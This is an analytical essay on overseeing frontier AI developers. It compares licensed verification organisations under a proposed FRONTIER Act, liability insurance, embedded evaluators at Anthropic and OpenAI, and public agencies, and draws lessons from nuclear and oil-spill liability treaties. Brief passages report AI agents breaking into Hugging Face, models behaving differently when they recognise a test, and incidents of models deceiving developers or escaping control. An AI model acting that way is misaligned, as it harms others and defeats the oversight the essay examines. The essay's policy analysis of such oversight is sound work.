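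Under the two state schemes Weil describes, California's attorney general would have accredited the private organisations, and Connecticut's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs for a multi-year pilot. Virginia has told a state commission to study the model. Fathom, a non-profit where Ball is a fellow, backed SB 813 and has written model legislation.

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of the three. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four co-sponsors on July 23, 2026, and the House sent it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The IVO requirement applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, took in more than $5 billion over the past three years, and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in that time. Under the text of the U.S. House of Representatives'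 *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the checking would work as follows:

1. The developer hires a licensed IVO and gives it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The IVO also examines models that the developer uses only internally.
2. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer can't soften it first.
3. The developer has 14 days to say how it will fix any problems. The IVO then has a week to judge whether the fixes are adequate.
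4. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The IVO can't stop a release. Only the Secretary can suspend a model, first for up to 45 days and then for renewable 90-day periods. A company that disobeys could owe $10 million a day.

Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for not writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom also supports this flexibility, arguing that competing IVOs can improve their methods faster than Congress can rewrite a statute. But the bill's one fixed standard is hard to apply, because an IVO must decide whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Experts in testing models for dangerous behaviour have no special skill in estimating how many lives a model might save through medical research. An insurer's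 task is easier because it only has to estimate what it might pay.

### Who hires the checker?

Weil objects to these schemes because developers would usually choose and pay their own IVOs. Suppose one IVO normally asks for six weeks of extra testing before a release, and another asks for one. Releasing five weeks earlier could be worth billions of dollars to a developer, so the developer has good reason to hire the second IVO. The stricter IVO would either lose clients or relax its requirements.

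The FRONTIER Act addresses some of this. An IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry and disclose its funding sources. The Commerce Department can order an extra assessment at any time. It must also revoke an IVO's licence if models that the IVO verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. That exception could lead an IVO to recommend every fix it can think of, though its need for clients would discourage this.

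Nobody could sue an IVO over a catastrophe except for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without this immunity, a small auditor could owe billions of dollars for one bad report, so it would struggle to get insurance itself. But the immunity also means that an IVO's owners would lose only their business if its mistake helped cause a disaster.

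The government could fix much of the problem by choosing the auditor. The Indian state of Gujarat helped test this with factories that normally hired their own pollution auditors. Some factories instead got randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a common pool and had some of their readings rechecked. Those auditors were far less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limits, and the factories polluted less. Auditors hired by AI developers have the same conflict of interest, though judging a frontier model is much harder than measuring smoke.

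### Do insurers have better incentives?

Weil would instead require developers to carry liability insurance, so that whoever assesses the risk can lose money by underestimating it. This is an advantage for accidents that cost less than the policy limit. If an insurer that sold a $2 billion policy overlooks a weakness and a thief uses it to steal a model, the insurer could lose hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas an IVO that made the same mistake might lose its licence.

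But developers choose their insurers too, and can pick one that asks fewer questions. A careless insurer should eventually lose money on claims, but disasters are so rare that this could take decades. Until then, it looks more profitable than a careful one because it spends less on inspection. Developers would have no choice of insurer if a single mutual covered the whole industry, but they would own that mutual.

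The policy limit also restricts how much an insurer can justify spending on inspection. Suppose a $5 million test would cut the yearly chance of a $50 billion accident from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,000. The test would reduce the expected harm by $50 million a year. An insurer with a $2 billion limit would save only $2 million a year in expected claims, so it wouldn't pay for the test. It might still make the developer pay, but only if no other insurer would cover the developer without the test.

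An insurer may also be willing to cover a risk that the public would reject, because having money at stake leads it to charge for danger but not necessarily to prevent it. At a premium of 8% of coverage, a $2 billion policy brings in $160 million a year. Ignoring expenses and the cost of capital, the insurer makes money on average as long as the yearly chance of a full loss is below 8%. It could therefore profit from insuring a developer with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, since it would collect four times what it expected to pay out. If five developers each ran that risk independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be almost 1 in 10 every year.

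A law could combine the two models by letting the insurer choose and pay the IVO, which would then have no reason to please the developer. The insurer would get the experts it lacks, and the IVO would work for someone who loses money if its report is wrong. The IVO should still send its report to the government, because an insurer might otherwise keep quiet about a danger that its policy excludes.

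### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers began bringing in outside evaluators in 2026, though no law required it. In September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei promised evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this access matters. Outside testers have usually examined only the finished model, shortly before release. Such a test could not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. It also reveals little about whether the company's monitoring works, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. An insurer that relied on testing finished models would face the same limitations.

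Anthropic first chose the consulting firm Accenture as its independent evaluator. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will pay for the work directly. It says the money should come from a common pool or the government, but that neither source exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, so it has more than one reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

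In October, six staff from METR, a non-profit that relies mostly on donations, moved into Anthropic's offices. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave them equipment and can require some redactions. But Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, as Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

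METR's first publications under these terms give some idea of how much this independence is worth. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold, although Anthropic had disagreed. An evaluator trying to please Anthropic would not have published that. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), however, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping rival developers. METR could disclose the redactions, but readers still have to take METR's word for much of the argument.

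Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR admits that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of them. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job. The most serious complaint is that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

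OpenAI named four assessors in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is narrower than Altman promised. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded another AI safety group, saying none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

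Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but says the programme falls short of Altman's promise. He thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

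An insurer could demand better access than these evaluators have if the developer couldn't legally operate without insurance. But developers might tell an insurer less than they tell METR, because an insurer can raise the premium or refuse a claim over a damaging admission. Insurers also don't normally publish what they find. If METR had been working for an insurer, the public probably wouldn't know that it disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold.

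### How much inspection would the premiums buy?

Suppose the law required each of five developers to carry $2 billion of insurance. If the rates that insurers informally quoted to Trout held for policies this large, each developer would pay $120 million to $200 million a year, for a total of $600 million to $1 billion.

Most of that would go towards claims and the capital that insurers hold in case of a disaster. Nuclear insurance gives a rough ceiling for the rest. The 1981 study of nuclear premiums allowed about 20% for expenses, including sales, administration and engineers but not profit or contingencies. At the same rate, five AI developers' premiums would provide $120 million to $200 million for expenses. If a quarter of that went to inspection, which is only a guess, the insurers would spend $30 million to $50 million a year, or $6 million to $10 million per developer.

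That would be a lot compared with what the United States first spent on its testing body, but less than Britain's first commitment. Congress provided up to $10 million for the American body in 2024. The British government started its equivalent in 2023 with £100 million to cover more than one year. Both bodies have since changed their names and priorities, and their current budgets may be quite different.

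If Anthropic and Accenture each invest $1 billion in their deal over five years, they will spend $400 million a year between them. Even if only a tenth of that pays for evaluation, that is $40 million a year for one developer, at least four times what its insurer would spend on inspection. The better reason to prefer insurers is therefore that they can lose money by being too lenient, not that oversight is short of money.

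Insurance is also an expensive way to pay for inspection alone. On these assumptions, developers would pay $20 in premiums for every dollar of inspection. The other $19 helps to pay victims, but a government could raise the same $50 million for inspection by charging each developer a fee of $10 million, much as nuclear operators pay for their regulator. The FRONTIER Act includes a fee, but only to cover the cost of registering developers. It wouldn't pay for officials to supervise the IVOs or test models themselves.

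### What only a government can do

| | IVO under the FRONTIER Act | Insurer with a $2 billion policy | Public agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of money | Fees from the developer | Part of the premium | Taxes or compulsory fees |
| Access | Set by law | Set by the policy | Set by law, and may include classified intelligence |
| Cost of being too lenient | Possible loss of its licence | Up to $2 billion | Political blame |
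| Expertise | Specialist testers, but few exist | Little so far, though it can hire testers | Hard to recruit at public salaries |
| Power to stop a release | None | Can refuse cover, if the law requires it | Can give a direct order, if the law allows it |

An agency's incentives aren't obviously better. Officials lose no money when they make a mistake. They might be too cautious, because the public notices a disaster more than a useful model that arrives six months late. They might also be too lenient if the president wants American companies to stay ahead of China's. An insurer is less exposed to both pressures, as long as its own limited losses are a reasonable guide to the danger.

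But a government has powers that private checkers lack. It can demand records that a company would withhold from its insurer or auditor, and punish the company for lying. It can also use classified intelligence. If a spy agency learned that a hostile government was planning to steal a particular model, officials could act on the warning, while an insurer's engineers might not be allowed to hear it.

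A government can also act against harm that nobody could sue over, such as AI-generated lies before an election.

Most importantly, a government can block a release. In June 2026 the American government made Anthropic cut off access to its Fable 5 model, days after launch. Hadfield writes that officials showed almost none of their evidence and that Anthropic disputed the danger. She concludes that the country needs neutral measurements. The episode also shows that the government could act within days, without waiting for a policy to come up for renewal. The FRONTIER Act would require written reasons for such decisions and allow an appeal. Emergency orders under the Act would be the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

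### What insurers need from the government

Insurers need information as well as liability law and a duty to insure. CSIS considers the lack of it their biggest problem, because they can't see which models their clients use or whether the safeguards clients describe exist. It notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a reliable way to verify such things. A government can help by standardizing tests, so that insurers can understand each other's results, and by requiring companies to report incidents.

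The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department, usually within 72 hours. These include model theft, loss of control, and serious attempts by a model to deceive its developer. The reports would be very useful to insurers, since most of these incidents never lead to a claim. But the bill restricts them to officials who need them. Everyone else would get only an annual summary, starting in 2028, that combines the incidents and removes names. If Congress wants insurers to help oversee frontier developers, it should let those that cover them read the reports in confidence.

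The bill could also hinder a state that wanted to use insurers. It would stop states from imposing new auditing or verification duties on AI developers to address catastrophic risk, including any duty to give outsiders access to a model for an assessment. A state could perhaps still require developers to carry insurance, because the bill doesn't mention it. But a developer would have a good argument against a state rule requiring it to open its models to the insurer's inspectors. If that argument succeeded, the insurance mandate would lack much of the inspection that was supposed to justify it.

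### Does private checking weaken public agencies?

Private checkers could weaken a public agency by hiring its staff. Few people can examine a frontier model well, and an IVO or an insurer can pay them far more than a government can. Legislators might also decide not to fund the agency because private checkers are already handling the problem. Gyges goes further and suspects that embedding METR at Anthropic could serve to avoid real oversight.

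Hadfield expects the opposite. If IVOs make testing a proper profession, more people will train for it, and the government can hire some of them and use the methods they develop. Tech Policy Press describes the field today as fragile, with many small assessors at risk of becoming financially dependent on the companies they assess. Steady demand from a legal requirement would probably help, at least after a few years, but until then everyone would be competing for the same experts.

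Nuclear power is a mildly encouraging precedent, because the insurers' engineers and the industry's own inspectors worked alongside a large regulator for decades without replacing it. But that regulator already had its own staff and legal powers when the industry set up its inspection body. American AI oversight would start with private checkers and a small public agency, so we can't infer much from nuclear power about whether the agency would grow.

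The FRONTIER Act would itself require a capable agency. Officials would have to decide whether an IVO's proposed tests are good enough, and notice when new technology has made them obsolete. If an IVO sent the Secretary an urgent warning and the developer insisted its model was safe, someone in the government would need to understand the evidence well enough to choose between them within days. A department that had never tested a frontier model would probably trust whichever side sounded more confident. Congress could reduce that risk by extending the bill's registration fee to pay for public testers who would repeat a sample of each IVO's tests.

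## Could liability and insurance work across borders?

A country can make a developer carry insurance only if it has some power over that developer. Suppose a company trains a model outside France, and a criminal uses it to attack a hospital in Lyon, where a patient dies. The patient's family has to find a court that will hear the case, establish which country's law applies, and then collect from a company that may own nothing in France. Governments have signed treaties to deal with similar problems after nuclear accidents and oil spills. These treaties work fairly well, but mainly among the countries that join.

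### The nuclear conventions

Most Western European countries belong to the Paris Convention of 1960 on nuclear liability, and many others to the Vienna Convention of 1963. WNTI's *Fundamentals of Nuclear Liability and International Framework* (2026) explains that the two conventions have the same main rules. A plant's operator is liable even if it took every care, nobody else is liable, and the operator must have insurance or other financial security. Normally only the courts of the country where the accident happened can hear claims. They must treat foreign victims like local ones, and other members of the same convention must enforce their judgments.

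Some of the treaties provide public money on top of what the operator owes. The table converts Special Drawing Rights, a unit defined by the International Monetary Fund, at about $1.40 each.

| Treaty | Minimum liability of the operator | Public money on top |
|---|---|---|
| Paris, with its Brussels supplement | €700 million | The country where the accident happened raises the total to €1.2 billion, and all members together add €300 million |
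| Vienna (1963) | $5 million at the 1963 gold price | None |
| Revised Vienna (1997) | About $420 million | None |
| Convention on Supplementary Compensation (1997) | About $420 million | About $165 million from all members together |

The original Vienna figure of $5 million is larger than it looks, because at the 1963 price of $35 an ounce it bought about 143,000 ounces of gold, which would now cost hundreds of millions of dollars. But even the €1.5 billion available under the Paris and Brussels conventions is little more than 1% of what Fukushima cost. Some countries go further. Germany, for example, sets no cap on liability and requires €2.5 billion of financial security.

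The Soviet Union belonged to neither the Paris nor the Vienna convention when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, so victims in other countries had no treaty to rely on. Governments have since linked the two groups, and any country can join the Convention on Supplementary Compensation if its law follows the same principles. Yet China, South Korea, Pakistan, Iran and South Africa all have nuclear plants and belong to none of these treaties, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Liability for Nuclear Damage*. China limits an operator's liability to 300 million yuan, or about €44 million, and the state provides up to 800 million yuan more. Those figures may be out of date, because the Chinese entry in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators' Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026) dates from 2011.

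These treaties also took a long time to come into force. The Convention on Supplementary Compensation took 18 years, as did the higher Paris amounts that members agreed in 2004. The World Nuclear Association partly blames the United States and France, which promoted rival treaties while other countries waited to see which treaty would win. An AI treaty could easily stall in the same way if the United States and China each backed their own.

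Insurers have cooperated across borders more easily than governments have. China's nuclear insurers take part in an international system of insurance pools even though China has not joined the nuclear liability treaties, and about half the capacity of the American liability pool comes from abroad. So a foreign insurer may share a plant's risk even where people harmed in other countries would have no claim under a treaty.

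### How the tanker system works

Outside the United States, which has its own law and fund, a tanker spill usually falls under an international system that governments set up through the United Nations' shipping agency. The IOPC Funds' *Explanatory Note* (2025) comes from the intergovernmental body that pays victims when the shipowner's cover runs out. The system works as follows:

1. The tanker's owner is strictly liable for pollution damage, with a few exceptions such as acts of war. A cap on this liability rises with the size of the ship, to about $119 million. An owner who caused the damage deliberately or recklessly loses the cap.
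2. An owner whose tanker carries more than 2,000 tonnes of oil, other than light fuels such as petrol, must insure that liability. The ship carries a certificate of insurance. Ports in member countries must require it even from ships registered in countries that haven't joined.
3. Victims sue in the country where the damage occurred, and can sue the insurer directly.
4. If the owner and insurer can't or needn't pay the full damage, the 1992 Fund raises the total to as much as $270 million. Some countries have also joined a Supplementary Fund, which raises it to almost $1 billion.
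5. Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea in member countries pay for the funds.

For example, a tanker of 100,000 gross tons might cause $300 million of damage. Its insurer would pay about $86 million and the 1992 Fund about $184 million. The remaining $30 million would go unpaid unless the affected country had joined the Supplementary Fund.

At the levy rates set in 2024, a company that received 10 million tonnes a year owed about £420,000. Like the tax behind the American fund, the levy doesn't vary with a tanker's safety, so any pressure on shipowners to be careful has to come from their own liability and their insurers.

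Those insurers are mostly mutuals known as P&I ("protection and indemnity") clubs. Twelve of them together cover about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage, The Royal Gazette reports. They also share large claims. West P&I, one of the twelve, says that in 2026 each club pays the first $10 million of a claim itself, the clubs pool the next $90 million, and reinsurance covers $2.25 billion above that, with a further $1 billion on top.

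If twelve clubs shared the pool equally, a $100 million claim would cost the shipowner's club $17.5 million and each of the others $7.5 million. Each club therefore has reason to care which ships the others accept. A mutual for AI developers could also have members in several countries without a treaty.

### Iranian oil in 2012

Port checks made the 2012 insurance sanctions on Iranian oil effective. The clubs insured most of the world's tankers, so shipowners could not easily find other cover, and CSIS notes that owners became unwilling to take on cargoes they could not unload.

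The loss of insurance was one reason Iran's exports fell, but European countries also stopped buying Iranian oil, and American sanctions made it hard for anyone else to pay for it. Japan kept importing some by offering a government guarantee of up to $7.6 billion in place of the missing cover. A government that wants a trade to continue can replace the insurer if the port accepts its guarantee.

Other tankers have since carried sanctioned oil with doubtful insurance or none. According to the IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026), several governments expressed deep concern about the growth of this "shadow fleet". Turkey said insurance policies can be hard to verify and suggested that countries share lists of reliable insurers. A certificate is only useful if the port can tell whether the insurer would pay, and a country buying cheap oil may not want to check carefully.

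The barge *Gulfstream* shows what can happen when these checks fail. It capsized off Tobago in February 2024 and spilled an estimated 4,650 tonnes of fuel oil, some of which reached Bonaire. It had no insurer, so no insurer had a reason to inspect it, and investigators still don't know who owned it. Angola later arrested the tug that had been towing it, but the tug escaped. The owner has paid nothing, and the 1992 Fund is compensating the victims. By the end of 2025 the Fund had received claims of $48.5 million and paid about $6.5 million.

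Sanctions may have made this problem worse by giving shipowners a reason to do without reputable insurers. If governments used an AI insurance mandate to keep out a rival's companies, those companies would have a similar reason to get around it.

### What could serve as a port for AI?

| Checkpoint | Who would ask for proof of insurance | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Market access | Regulators, app stores and large customers | Downloaded models and accidents during internal testing |
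| Cloud computing | Companies that rent out computing power | Developers that own their data centers |
| Chips | Chipmakers and exporting governments | Chips already sold or smuggled, and countries that make their own |
| Data center licenses | The government where the building stands | Data centers in countries that don't want to check |

A condition on market access would be the closest match to the rule that ports must check ships from non-member countries. The European Union could require proof of insurance from any company that sells a frontier model there, wherever it trained the model. Most commercial developers want European customers, so they would have a strong reason to comply. The requirement might not help the family in Lyon, though. The criminal could have used a downloaded copy, or an account in another country, and the developer might never have sold anything in France.

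The other checkpoints could catch a developer before it trains the model. According to Vasquez Maignan (2024), no country will authorise a shipment of nuclear material without the relevant insurance. A cloud company could similarly refuse to start a large training run without a valid certificate. But unlike a tanker, which has to return to port with every cargo, a model has to cross a border only once before people can copy it anywhere.

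Another problem with chips is that a seller can check the buyer's insurance at the sale, but the policy may lapse a year later while the chips still work. With data centers, a government can renew licenses every year and shut down a data center whose operator loses its insurance, so licensing is probably the strongest check on developers in countries that cooperate. For developers elsewhere, governments would have to rely on restricting access to customers, foreign cloud services and chips, all of which matter less to a country that has its own.

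### Collecting from a developer abroad

If the family wins €3 million in a French court but the developer has no assets in Europe, the family has to ask a court in the developer's country to enforce the judgment. American courts often enforce foreign money judgments if the trial was fair and the foreign court had authority over the defendant. A developer that did no business in France would dispute that authority.

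The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 would be of limited help in enforcing judgments abroad. For deaths and injuries, its main rule applies only if the act that directly caused the harm took place in the country whose court decided the case. A developer sued abroad would argue that the act took place at home, where it designed the safeguards. Neither the United States nor China was a party to the convention when it took effect in 2023.

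Compulsory insurance could avoid much of this difficulty. If French law let victims sue the insurer directly, as the tanker treaty does, and required the insurer to keep enough assets in France, the family could collect without going abroad. The insurer could protect itself by charging the developer in advance. Making it easier for victims to collect is a good reason to require foreign developers to carry insurance, even if the insurer does nothing to make their models safer.

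Governments are harder to sue than companies. Most countries' courts won't hear claims against a foreign state over its military or other official acts, but they generally allow claims over commercial ones. The family could probably sue a state-owned company that sold the model the criminal used, but probably not a foreign army that used its own model to attack the hospital.

Existing liability treaties have gaps for military activity. The 1992 Fund doesn't pay for spills from warships, and the Convention on Supplementary Compensation covers only nuclear installations used for peaceful purposes. Governments would almost certainly insist on leaving military models out of an AI treaty too, and could then move their riskiest work into military laboratories.

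A state could also insure its own developer. WNTI lists state guarantees, captive insurers and self-insurance among the kinds of security that nuclear operators may use. Under an AI treaty with the same rule, a state-owned developer might need only a promise from its finance ministry to cover damages. The victims might well get paid, but no independent insurer would have inspected the developer.

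### A treaty or fund for AI

Detailed proposals for international AI liability seem scarce. Trout, Weil and Stetler design their schemes mainly for the United States. Tran considers harm across borders and suggests combining strict liability, compensation funds and risk-sharing between countries, but deliberately does not propose a specific institution.

One of Tran's models is the compensation scheme for COVID-19 vaccines run by international bodies including the World Health Organization. People who suffered serious side effects didn't have to prove that anyone was at fault, and the scheme could cover people in countries with weak courts. An AI fund could compensate someone hurt by a foreign chatbot in the same way. Tran has doubts about using public money for AI risks, which is a reason to make the AI companies pay for the fund.

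Governments would also have to agree on what counts as an AI incident and whom to hold liable. A nuclear operator is usually a large company, while the company that deploys an AI system may be a start-up in a poor country. Making the original developer liable would give victims a richer defendant, but that developer may have had no control over later changes to the model. Tran thinks rivalry between the United States and China would make any agreement harder to reach.

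Even an uncontroversial fund can take a long time to set up. Governments agreed in 2010 on a convention for chemical spills, modelled on the oil system, but by February 2026 only eight of the twelve countries it needs had joined. The IOPC Funds expect it to take effect in 2027. Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden planned to join at the same time to share the costs more fairly. The first countries to join an AI fund would also worry about paying too much.

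The oil funds show that a levy can support an international body, although Tran doesn't propose an international AI agency financed by premiums or levies. The funds serve 123 countries with 26 staff, at a cost of about £5.4 million in 2025, and bill oil companies directly. A levy of 0.1% on Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 would have raised $16 million, more than twice that cost. But an agency that tested frontier models would need much more money, because the oil funds' staff mainly handle claims and don't inspect tankers.

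The United States is only an observer at the oil funds, and China's membership covers only Hong Kong. The funds can operate without either country's full membership because they charge companies that receive oil in member countries, wherever the oil came from. An AI fund could similarly charge large buyers of AI services in its member countries. That would raise money for victims and testers without American or Chinese consent, but the testers would still need developers in those two countries to give them access.
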